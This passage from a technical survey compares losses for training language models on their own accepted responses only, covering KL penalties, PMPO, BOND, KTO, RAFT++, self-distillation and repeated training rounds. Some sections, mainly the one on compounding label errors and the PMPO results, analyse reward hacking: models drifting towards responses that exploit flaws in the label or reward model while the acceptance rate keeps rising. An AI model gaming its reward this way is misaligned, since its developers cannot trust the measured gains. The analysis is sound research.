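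Zhu and colleagues base their token analysis on a loss that uses the token's probability, whereas the loss here uses its logarithm. Using the probability multiplies every logit change by $\pi_a$. For an accepted token with probability 0.01, the logit rises by 0.99 under the logarithm but by only 0.0099 under the probability. When the model trains on its own samples, a loss based on probability counts that probability twice, once through sampling and again through the gradient, and so favours responses that are already common. The difference matters less for their experiments because their training loss divides each token's probability by its value at sampling, which cancels the extra factor at the first step.

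Maximizing the probability instead of its logarithm can still help on text from other sources. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on an existing set of mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7% on five benchmarks with the logarithm and 36.5% with the probability. On text puzzles unlike anything in the models' pretraining data, the logarithm worked better. Li and colleagues conclude that tokens the model finds very unlikely are often worth ignoring when it already knows the subject well, but carry most of what it needs to learn when it doesn't. A model's own accepted responses probably contain fewer such tokens, so the gain may be smaller in positive-only training.

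### Which failure to avoid

The loss includes no rejected responses, so it can't distinguish one failure from another. Suppose response C contains an arithmetic slip and D reveals a customer's address. The accepted set would be the same if both were harmless. In the single step described above, C's probability falls by a third, from 0.300 to 0.199, while D's falls by only a fifth, from 0.100 to 0.081. The more serious failure declines more slowly because it was rarer at the start. Stricter labels can't help, because both responses already have a label of zero. The developer would need a loss that penalises D directly, or more accepted responses that show what to do instead.

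The loss also treats a rejected response like one the model never sampled. This wouldn't matter if a developer could label every possible response, because any response that wasn't accepted would then be known to be bad. With only eight samples, knowing that a particular response failed is useful, and positive-only training discards that information.

The loss also doesn't identify where a failed response went wrong, and training can make a failure more likely if it shares text with a success. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution have the same opening, which the model writes 10% of the time, and then diverge with equal probability. Training on the correct solution might raise the opening's probability to 20% and shift the split to 60–40. The correct solution would rise from 5% to 12%, but the incorrect one would also rise, from 5% to 8%. The model might still succeed more often overall,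 because the added probability could come mostly from other incorrect solutions. Penalising the incorrect solution as well would make its last part less likely, but also the shared opening, unless the developer could identify where the two diverge and penalise only the text after that point.

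## KL terms and other changes to the loss

Training with the likelihood loss can make a model stop producing rare correct answers, and it makes no use of failed responses. Researchers have tried to fix one or both problems by adding terms to the loss, reweighting it or replacing its target. Most of these changes need more than accepted responses, so their value for positive-only training depends on what they still do when every example is labeled "desirable".

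### A penalty for leaving the reference model

A common addition is a KL penalty that keeps the policy near the reference model. It can be KL(reference, policy), which mainly penalises dropping the reference model's responses, or KL(policy, reference), which mainly penalises producing responses that the reference model rarely would.

The direction of the KL term matters most when the responses that disappear are bad. In the four-response example from the previous section, A, B, C and D have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and only A and B are desirable. A policy that matches the filtered distribution never produces C or D, so KL(reference, policy) is infinite, while KL(policy, reference) is 0.511 nats.

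Most reinforcement learning from human feedback penalises KL(policy, reference). With reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the objective and the policy that maximises it are

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If accepted responses get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, a KL weight of $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the pass rate in the example from 0.60 to 0.92. A stays five times as likely as B. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered distribution.

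Abdolmaleki and colleagues use KL(reference, policy) in their method, PMPO. Its full objective, which training maximises, is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi_\theta]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi_\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two labels. The KL term comes from rewriting the filtered distribution as everything the reference model produces minus its failures. Apart from a constant, $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}},\pi_\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood of the reference model's unfiltered responses. Raising it teaches the policy to imitate all of them, and the rejection term then removes the bad ones.

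The two cancel exactly on the failures only if $\beta$ equals one divided by the failure rate, which is 2.5 for the example's failure rate of 0.4. The table shows the weight on each response's log-probability when training uses only rejected responses ($\alpha=0$).

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the KL term | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| From the rejection term | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
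| Net weight | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The net weights have the same five-to-one ratio as the filtered distribution, so in expectation this is the same as training on accepted responses. With a smaller $\beta$, the weights on C and D are negative, and the objective can grow without bound as their probabilities shrink. With a larger $\beta$, the best policy still produces some failures. For example, its pass rate is 0.75 at $\beta=5$.

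In accept-only training ($\alpha=1$), there are no negative weights to balance, and the penalty has a clear cost. The best policy is a mixture of the filtered distribution $q$ and the reference model:

$$\pi^*=\frac{q+\beta\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1+\beta}$$

In the example, the model's pass rate is 1 without a KL penalty, 0.87 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.73 at $\beta=2$, because the penalty also trains the model to imitate the reference model's failures. But the penalty protects rare correct answers. If the accepted sample happens not to include B, the likelihood loss pushes B's probability towards zero, while a penalty with $\beta=0.5$ holds it at 0.033. Earlier work on positive feedback added a KL term for a similar reason, to prevent a rapid loss of entropy.

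Abdolmaleki and colleagues calculate the KL over the whole vocabulary at each token of a response sampled from the reference model. This requires the reference model's full token probabilities but no extra sampling. Estimating KL(policy, reference) would instead require sampling from the policy, which changes throughout training.

The researchers tested KL weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid run. Accept-only training performed about equally well at every weight. Reject-only training needed a weight above 1. Training on both labels worked over a wider range of weights than reject-only training, but needed a weight above 0.5 to reach its best performance on every task.

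The penalty preserves failures, but it had little effect on accept-only training, probably because the researchers regularly replaced the reference model with the current policy. If each update reached the optimum above, a weight of 0.5 would cut the failure rate by two thirds each time and a weight of 2 would cut it by one third, so both would eventually bring it close to zero. With a fixed reference model, the failures would remain.

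The same pattern appeared in their Gemma 2B experiment, which used 500,000 chat prompts. Accept-only training was stable at every weight, while reject-only training needed a high weight. Using both labels raised the reward fastest, but the resulting model was also the first to exploit flaws in the reward model. Penalising failures helps only while the reward model can detect them, and midway through training this model picked up a behaviour that made it do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

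An experiment with a robot arm shows how a KL term can preserve bad behaviour. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects, many of them poor, and labelled the steps in the first 40,000 as good or bad. Training the arm to imitate all the recordings, including the poor ones, served as the KL term.

| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 24 |
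| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Accepted steps and imitation of all recordings | 26 |
| Rejected steps and imitation of all recordings | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Adding imitation to the accepted steps didn't help, because nothing in the loss cancelled the bad recordings. The researchers chose the data to make this effect strong, so the gap would usually be smaller. Still, the result agrees with their derivation that the KL weight should approach zero as training relies more on accepted responses. A developer with reliable labels can leave out the KL penalty, unless the accepted sample is so small that it misses many correct answers.

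### Forward, reverse and Jeffreys objectives

The direction of the KL divergence also matters when the target is the filtered distribution. Likelihood training minimises the forward KL from the filtered distribution to the policy. The reverse KL would be infinite because the filtered distribution gives rejected responses a probability of exactly zero, while a language model gives every response some nonzero probability, however small.

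One way around this is to give failures a small label value $\varepsilon$ instead of zero. The reverse KL then becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi,q_\varepsilon)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+P_\pi(\text{failure})\,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}+\text{constant}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, each failure adds 4.6 nats to the loss. This is reinforcement learning with a penalty for failures, so minimising the loss requires the policy's failed responses as well as its successful ones.

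Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, avoid the problem by replacing the pass-or-fail filter with ranks. Their target is the distribution of the best of $N$ samples from the reference model. Let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the chance that a random sample is no better than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the chance that it is worse. The best of $N$ is $y$ when no sample is better than $y$ but not all are worse, so if there are no ties,

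$$\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}}(y)=p_{\le}(y)^N-p_{<}(y)^N$$

Suppose a reward model ranks B above A, and both above C and D.

| Response, from best to worst | Reference probability | Best of four |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1 | 0.3439 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.6305 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.0255 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

D keeps a small probability, $0.1^4$, so both divergences are finite. When training starts from the reference model, the forward KL is 0.51 nats and the reverse KL is 1.19 nats. The ranking also raises B's probability relative to A's, which a pass-or-fail label can't do.

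Minimising the forward KL to the best-of-$N$ distribution is ordinary fine-tuning on the best of $N$ samples. Minimising the reverse KL is a policy-gradient method with a KL(policy, reference) penalty of weight $1/(N-1)$. Its reward is approximately $\log p_{\le}(y)$, where $p_{\le}(y)$ is the probability that a response from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$. The reward is −4.6 for a response at the bottom 1%, −0.69 for a median response and 0 for the best possible response, so it discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones. It depends only on rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores doesn't change it.

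BOND combines the two directions in a Jeffreys divergence, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}},\pi_\theta)+w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{BoN}})$$

Sessa and colleagues compared weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 by training a T5 model to summarise news articles, with $N=8$ and 16 samples per prompt to estimate the ranks. The equal mixture reduced both divergences, and its summaries ranked about as high as those from reverse KL alone. Summaries from forward KL alone, the positive-only version, ranked lower. This is direct evidence that learning from poor samples can help, though it comes from one task and an automatic reward model.

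J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, uses $N=2$ and compares the policy with an anchor, a slowly moving average of the policy's earlier weights. Choosing the best of two samples from a best-of-two policy is equivalent to choosing the best of four, so small improvements compound. Two anchor samples are too few to estimate a response's rank well, so J-BOND gives the policy's response a reward of $-\log 16$ if it is worse than both and zero otherwise. A median response is worse than both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-\log 2$, which matches the log of its true rank of 0.5.

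On Gemma 7B, J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given distance from the reference model than REINFORCE did with any of four KL weights from 0.001 to 1. In tests on Gemma 2B, an extra KL(policy, anchor) penalty slowed the policy's drift and further improved the trade-off between reward and distance. Google used J-BOND to fine-tune the Gemma 1.1 models.

The direction of the KL matters less as the policy approaches its target. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient close to the target. For a target of (0.5, 0.5), both divergences are 0.0008 nats when the policy is (0.52, 0.48), but at (0.9, 0.1) forward KL is 0.511 nats and reverse KL is 0.368. So a developer whose policy is already near its target will probably gain more from better labels or more samples than from changing direction. With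 a hard filter, the result doesn't apply to reverse KL, which stays infinite however close the policy gets.

When the model is further from the target, the direction of the KL term can matter more than the source of the training responses. Zucchet and Linderman trained a small Qwen3 model to match larger teacher models on mathematics problems, using responses from either the small model or the teacher. Forward KL raised the small model's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. The source of the responses had an effect two to three times smaller. Each curve came from a single run, but the order of the curves was the same for all three teachers.

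They also prove that when forward-KL training converges, the policy's average entropy on the training data equals its training loss. A model that can't match its accepted responses therefore ends up too uncertain rather than too narrow. Entropy can still fall relative to the starting model, because filtering often makes the target narrower. In the four-response example, the reference model has an entropy of 1.17 nats and the filtered distribution has an entropy of 0.45 nats.

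### KTO when every example is desirable

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Let $r$ be a response's log-ratio, the quantity written $h(y)$ in the DPO loss. The KTO loss is

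$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}[\lambda_y-v(x,y)],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r-z_0)) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0-r)) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each of the two labels counts, and $\lambda_y$ denotes whichever weight applies. $\beta$ controls how quickly the value levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. Sampling from the policy to measure it would be slow, so the method estimates it by pairing each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

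If every example is desirable, only one case of the loss remains:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))\big]$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda_D=1$, a response whose log-ratio is 5 has a value of 0.62 when the reference point is 0 and 0.50 when the reference point is 5. The same increase in a response's likelihood therefore gives it a lower value if the model has moved far from the reference model in general. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that this forces the model to learn what makes a response desirable.

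That argument is weaker for desirable examples alone, because training treats $z_0$ as a constant and sends no gradient through it. The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_D\,\beta\,\sigma(1-\sigma)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

with $\sigma$ evaluated at $\beta(r-z_0)$. This is likelihood training with a different weight on each response. In the example, the weight is 0.0235 when $z_0$ is 0 and 0.0250 when it is 5, so the higher reference point slightly increases the push on the response even though its value is lower. Nothing pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

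The loss still limits how long each response influences training. A response's weight is highest when $r=z_0$ and shrinks as $r$ moves away in either direction. With $z_0=0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight halves once the response's log-probability has risen by 17.6 nats. For a 200-token response, each token's probability has then risen by only about 9%. The weight is also tiny for responses that have become much less likely than under the reference model. This reduces the harm from mislabelled examples, but it can stop the model from learning difficult ones.

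When Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B on both desirable and undesirable examples, removing the reference point $z_0$ lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 49.5% on GSM8K and from 52.6% to 49.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. DPO scored 40.0% on GSM8K and 44.1% on BIG-Bench Hard.

To test KTO on unbalanced data, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and kept all the undesirable ones. They recommend choosing the weights on desirable and undesirable examples, $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, so that $\lambda_D n_D/(\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of examples. For the 90% cut, they set $\lambda_D=13.33$ and $\lambda_U=1$, and Llama-7B still did better than it did after DPO on the full set of pairs. This shows that KTO can work when most examples are undesirable, whereas in the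 positive-only case all of them are desirable.

In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) removed desirable and undesirable examples in turn. They used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The probability of a response is hard to compute for such models, so they used an estimated lower bound on its logarithm. They weighted the examples so that both labels had equal total influence. Removing desirable examples reduced the trained model's win rate against the original model much more than removing undesirable ones did.

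That result is encouraging for positive-only training, but neither paper's imbalance results include a run on desirable examples alone. The weighting rules don't cover that case, since they would require dividing by zero or setting $\lambda_D$ to zero.

The choice of reference point could also matter more without undesirable examples. Jindal and colleagues replaced $z_0$ with the average log-ratio of the batch, which raised win rates by 5 to 9 points over using no reference point. If every example were desirable, this average would rise along with the log-ratios of the individual responses. The responses' weights would then stay near the maximum, which would largely remove the limit on how long each response influences training. Setting $z_0$ to zero would preserve that limit.

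### Importance ratios and clipping

RAFT++ corrects for samples that no longer come from the current policy, and limits how far one batch can change it. Xiong and colleagues sampled responses to 1,024 prompts at a time but used mini-batches of 512, so some updates relied on slightly old samples. The correction uses each token's importance ratio:

$$s_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

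The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\mathbf{1}[y\text{ accepted}]\;\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(s_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(s_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the batch of sampled responses and the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. At the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the same as for likelihood training averaged over each response's tokens. Because of that averaging, a token in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as one in a 1,000-token response.

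In positive-only training, only the upper clipping limit matters, because the minimum in the clipped objective always equals the unclipped term when the probability ratio is below 1. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token sampled at a probability of 0.5 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.6, and one sampled at 0.01 stops at 0.012. Clipping doesn't push these probabilities back down, so it limits the size of a step but doesn't keep the policy close to a fixed reference model.

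Xiong and colleagues found that adding importance ratios to RAFT without clipping made it perform worse, but adding both ratios and clipping made it perform better. They suggest that clipping rarely takes effect, but prevents damaging updates when a ratio is far from 1.

Raising only the upper limit, from 0.2 to 0.28, kept entropy steadier and improved the later stages of training on Llama-3.2-3B. A likely reason is that the 0.2 limit slows the growth of rare tokens' probabilities. A token that started at 0.01 and reached the limit on ten successive batches would end at about 0.06 with a limit of 0.2 and 0.12 with a limit of 0.28. The tighter limit affects common tokens less, because their probabilities can't rise above 1 under either setting.

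### Token-level self-distillation

Token-level self-distillation gives the model a target for every token, whereas all the losses so far evaluate a response as a whole. It works like the token-level form of context distillation described earlier, except that the teacher copy of the model is given extra information $z$, such as a worked solution, instead of an instruction.

The student first samples a response to the plain prompt. At each position, both copies then read the response so far and give their probabilities for the next token:

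$$p_t=\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad q_t=\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<t})$$

The loss is the average divergence between $p_t$ and $q_t$ over the response, and only the student receives gradients.

In the pen problem, suppose the student gives "Divide", "Four" and "Multiply" probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 as its first word. The teacher, which sees the solution, gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One gradient step of size one on the forward KL changes the student's logits by +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, and its probabilities become 0.39, 0.26 and 0.35. Both correct openings, "Divide" and "Four", become more likely, but likelihood training on an accepted response that began with "Divide" made "Four" less likely.

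The student can also learn from a response that ends in a wrong answer, because the teacher's probabilities indicate which tokens would have been better at each point. The method is therefore not positive-only training. It doesn't require a label on the response, but the teacher must be given useful information.

Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, had the model create that information itself. Given only a topic, Gemma 4 wrote a question, an explanation and an answer. They kept questions that the model answered the same way in a fresh context and after rewording, and discarded those that the student already answered reliably. The teacher was a moving average of the student's weights. They compared the teacher's and student's distributions using a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures each distribution's distance from a mixture of the two. At their setting,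 no token can contribute more than 0.5 nats, so a single strange prediction from the teacher can't dominate an update.

The table compares methods trained on the same generated data. Fine-tuning imitated the generated answers, and GRPO rewarded agreement with them.

| Training | Gemma 4 E2B, without thinking | Gemma 4 E4B, with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning on generated answers | 40.0% | 72.2% |
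| GRPO | 39.3% | 71.3% |
| Token-level self-distillation | 45.6% | 76.0% |

Each figure is an average over three benchmarks for the smaller model and four for the larger one. Self-distillation had one advantage unrelated to its loss, because the researchers evaluated the averaged teacher, which was more accurate than the student.

A further experiment on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, isolated the effect of giving the teacher extra information. The smaller model scored 37.5% before training. After training, it scored 40.6% when the teacher received nothing extra, 40.2% when the teacher received an explanation and answer for a different problem, and 47.7% when they were for the same problem. About seven points of the ten-point gain therefore came from information about the problem itself.

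Wrong answers hurt self-distillation less than fine-tuning. When Sick and colleagues turned off their filters and replaced 75% of the answers with wrong ones, fine-tuning fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, below the untrained model, while self-distillation fell from 42.7% to 40.8%. A teacher given a wrong answer can still use the model's existing knowledge, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to copy the answer. But self-distillation can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and the filters can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

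The main danger is a collapse in entropy. Extra information makes the teacher more certain, the student learns that certainty, and it carries over to the next teacher. Zucchet and Linderman trained Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions and saw entropy collapse with reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the current student. Using a slowly moving average of the student's weights as the teacher prevented the collapse, as did a divergence midway between forward and reverse KL. When entropy did not collapse, these settings changed performance by only a few percentage points.

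### Comparison of the losses

When a developer has only accepted responses, plain likelihood and RAFT++ are the two options supported by direct evidence. The other losses need more information or have not been tested in that setting.

| Loss | Data needed | Known risks |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Accepted responses | Loses rare correct answers; can't treat one failure as worse than another |
| Likelihood with KL(reference, policy) | Accepted responses and the reference model's token probabilities | Preserves the reference model's failures if it stays fixed |
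| Reward with KL(policy, reference) | Rewards for fresh samples and the reference model's probabilities | Sensitive to the penalty weight; can exploit a flawed reward model |
| PMPO with both labels | Accepted and rejected responses, which need not be paired, and the reference model's token probabilities | Unstable if the KL weight is too low; exploited the reward model first |
| BOND | Several scored samples per prompt | Depends on the reward model's ranking; favours the best response even when all are poor |
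| KTO | Desirable and undesirable responses, which need not be paired, and the reference model's probabilities | May neglect difficult examples; little evidence for desirable examples alone |
| RAFT++ | Accepted responses and their token probabilities when sampled | Unstable without clipping; a tight upper limit can speed up entropy loss |
| Token-level self-distillation | Prompts and extra information for the teacher | Entropy collapse with reverse KL or a teacher that changes too quickly |

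## What repeated rounds do to the model

If the label is an exact yes or no and the model fits the filtered data perfectly, only the first round changes the model. That round removes every rejected response, so every later sample passes the filter. In the four-response example, A stays five times as likely as B no matter how many rounds follow.

Real runs can keep improving because each round uses a limited number of samples and the model fits them imperfectly. Later rounds also produce successes on prompts where earlier rounds produced none. If the pass rate on a prompt is 0.02, the chance that 32 samples contain no success is 52%. If training on other prompts raises the pass rate to 0.1, that chance falls to 3%.

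### ReST-EM over three rounds

Singh and colleagues ran ReST-EM on Google's PaLM 2 models in 2023. They drew 32 samples for each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and, in separate runs, 64 samples for each of 2,342 introductory programming problems from the APPS dataset. They kept at most ten correct solutions per problem and started each round of fine-tuning from the base model.

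On mathematics, test accuracy rose over three rounds, but the gains after the first were small. PaLM 2-L, the largest model, gained 6.34 points in total. On programming, most of the improvement came in the first round, and further rounds lowered scores on both APPS and HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising for both mathematics and programming. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would affect APPS more because it has about a third as many problems as the mathematics set. Restarting from the base model didn't prevent the decline, because every round reused the same problems.

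The researchers also checked whether the later rounds helped only by supplying more data. One round with three times as many samples per problem gave PaLM 2-L an accuracy of 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. Three ordinary rounds used the same total number of samples as the single large round and scored 1.6 points higher. That difference is modest, given that the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs and saw a small unexplained drop elsewhere when they doubled the number of training problems.

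### Choices between rounds

Fine-tuning leaves much of the starting model in place, so it matters whether each round restarts from the base model or continues from the current one. If training fitted the data perfectly, both would produce the same policy. Singh and colleagues found better transfer after restarting, based on one comparison in which they trained a PaLM 2 coding model on APPS and tested transfer on HumanEval.

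A developer who carries the weights over between rounds can limit the damage in other ways. Sick and colleagues did this, but they generated new problems each round and removed any that duplicated earlier ones, so the model didn't train repeatedly on one small set. Their averaged teacher also reduced how much errors in one batch affected the next batch's targets. But their method was token-level self-distillation, so its success doesn't show that carrying weights over is equally safe when a model trains only on accepted responses.

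Refreshing the samples often keeps the training data close to what the current model writes, but the developer has to switch constantly between sampling and training. Singh and colleagues warn that refreshing after every small batch takes a lot of compute for large models, and that the model can drift far enough from its pretrained version to get worse at other tasks. Their own method uses a few large rounds and is easier to run.

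Each new batch can replace the old data, as in ReST-EM, or be added to it. Old accepted responses preserve solutions that the latest model no longer writes, and they don't have to be generated again. But they came from a weaker model, so a larger share of them may be bad responses mislabeled as good. The developer also has to decide how many times to train on each response, which affects how quickly the model's answers lose variety.

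### Why runs narrow without selection

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) isolated this effect by removing the filter. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 trivia questions, was then trained on all of its answers, and answered the same questions again. Over four rounds, each starting from the previous round's weights, the entropy of the generated answers fell from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token.

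In theory, a model that trains on exact samples from its own distribution has no reason to change. The average gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]=\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Each batch still moves the model at random, with no consistent direction across updates. The standard loop broke this condition by training on each answer twice and by using top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen limit, here 95%.

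| Passes over each answer | Sampling | Entropy kept per round | Entropy lost over four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Top-p | 79.5% | 60% |
| Two, using half of the answers | Top-p | 88.1% | 40% |
| Two | Exact | 85.6% | 46% |
| One | Top-p | 94.4% | 21% |
| One | Exact | 100.3% | None |

Repetition had the larger effect. Training twice on half of the answers takes as many steps as training once on all of them, but it made the model lose about twice as much entropy. To see why, suppose a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. A training step of size 0.1 on one of them raises its probability to 0.525. A second pass over the same answer raises it to 0.549, whereas training on a fresh sample would be almost as likely to reverse the first step as to reinforce it.

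Top-p sampling removes rare tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.96 and another 0.04, the sampler always picks the first, and training then makes it even more likely. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of positions. After five rounds, this was true at 90% of positions, so the sampler left out more of the model's remaining variety.

With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later. That run and the other exact-sampling run each used one random seed, while the three top-p results are averages over three. The flat result agrees with the zero-gradient argument, but a larger test would be useful.

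On 600 multiple-choice questions, the standard loop barely changed accuracy, which went from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Rescaling the model's output probabilities after each round, to restore their original average entropy, corrected most of the overconfidence without any labels. It would not bring back answers whose probability had already fallen close to zero.

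In one variation, Sumit and colleagues kept only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. The model retained 83.0% of its entropy per round, compared with 88.1% when they kept a random half. This was another single-seed result, but it suggests that using a model's own confidence as the label speeds up narrowing. In another variation, they replaced half of the answers with the dataset's reference answers. Entropy then rose by 31% per round, and the model became underconfident.

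These experiments had no correctness filter, so they don't show how narrowing interacts with selection for correct answers. Some loss of entropy is desirable when it comes from removing wrong answers. A developer can avoid the loss caused by repetition by drawing more samples instead of repeating scarce ones, and the loss caused by truncation by sampling from the full distribution. Sampling from the full distribution may lower the pass rate, however, because unlikely tokens include mistakes.

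Sampling at a low temperature narrows the policy in a similar way. A temperature of 0.7 raises each token's probability to the power 1/0.7, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and are equally likely to lead to an accepted response, perfect fitting raises the first token's probability to 0.88 after one round, 0.94 after two and 0.98 after three. Restarting from the base model each round doesn't prevent this, because the model still trains on the sharpened samples. Singh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and drew only from the 40 most likely tokens, but their fine-tuned PaLM 2-L still beat the base model on pass@k at every k they tested, so any narrowing did not outweigh the gains.

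### How label errors compound

Users, paid raters and model judges may accept a response on one occasion and reject it on another. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that the label accepts response $y$. With perfect fitting, one round multiplies each response's probability by $a(y)$ and divides by the current average acceptance rate:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\frac{\pi_t(y)\,a(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[a]}$$

Repeating this $T$ times, with a fresh verdict in every round, gives

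$$\pi_T(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,a(y)^T$$

An exact label is the special case where $a(y)$ is always 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a higher power doesn't change it, which is why one round was enough.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses are correct, 5% exploit a flaw in the label, and 75% contain plain errors. The label accepts 90% of the correct responses, 95% of those that exploit the flaw, and 10% of those with plain errors.

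| Rounds | Correct | Exploit the label | Plain errors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 30.3% |
| 1 | 59.5% | 15.7% | 24.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 90.8% |
| 20 | 57.6% | 42.4% | Under 0.1% | 92.1% |
| 50 | 21.1% | 78.9% | Under 0.1% | 93.9% |

The first three rounds mainly remove plain errors, and the shares of exploits and correct responses both triple in the first round. After that, the outcome depends on the small difference between 0.95 and 0.90. Each round multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct responses by 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, so the ratio doubles about every 13 rounds, and exploits outnumber correct responses after 26. The share of correct responses peaks after three rounds but the acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the model was improving throughout.

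The result depends on whether the label's mistakes are random or fixed. The table assumes that every plain error has a 10% chance of passing each time. A test suite might instead always accept the same tenth of the errors and reject the others. If all its verdicts were fixed, the shares would stop changing after the first round, with exploits at 15.7% and plain errors at 24.8%. Most real labels probably make both kinds of mistake.

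For random mistakes, a developer can get the same selection without extra rounds by asking for several independent verdicts on each response. Keeping only responses that pass three times out of three gives the same distribution as three rounds with one verdict each. This removes plain errors and favours exploits as much as the extra rounds would.

Repetition also magnifies weak preferences. In Russo's example, the two options succeeded 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round barely changed the policy, but after 50 rounds it would choose the better option 73% of the time. A writing style that raters only slightly prefer could come to dominate in the same way.

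### Theory of retraining on curated data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of compounding for image generators. Its example is a service that shows a user four images for each prompt. The user picks one, which ends up in the training data of later models. Each image $y$ has a reward $r(y)$, and the user picks from $K$ images with probabilities proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. As $K$ grows, one round multiplies the probability of each image by $e^{r(y)}$ and rescales, which matches the formula above if $a(y)$ is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

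This connects repeated rounds with the KL penalties described earlier. The policy proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,a(y)^T$ is also the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log a(y)]-\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)$$

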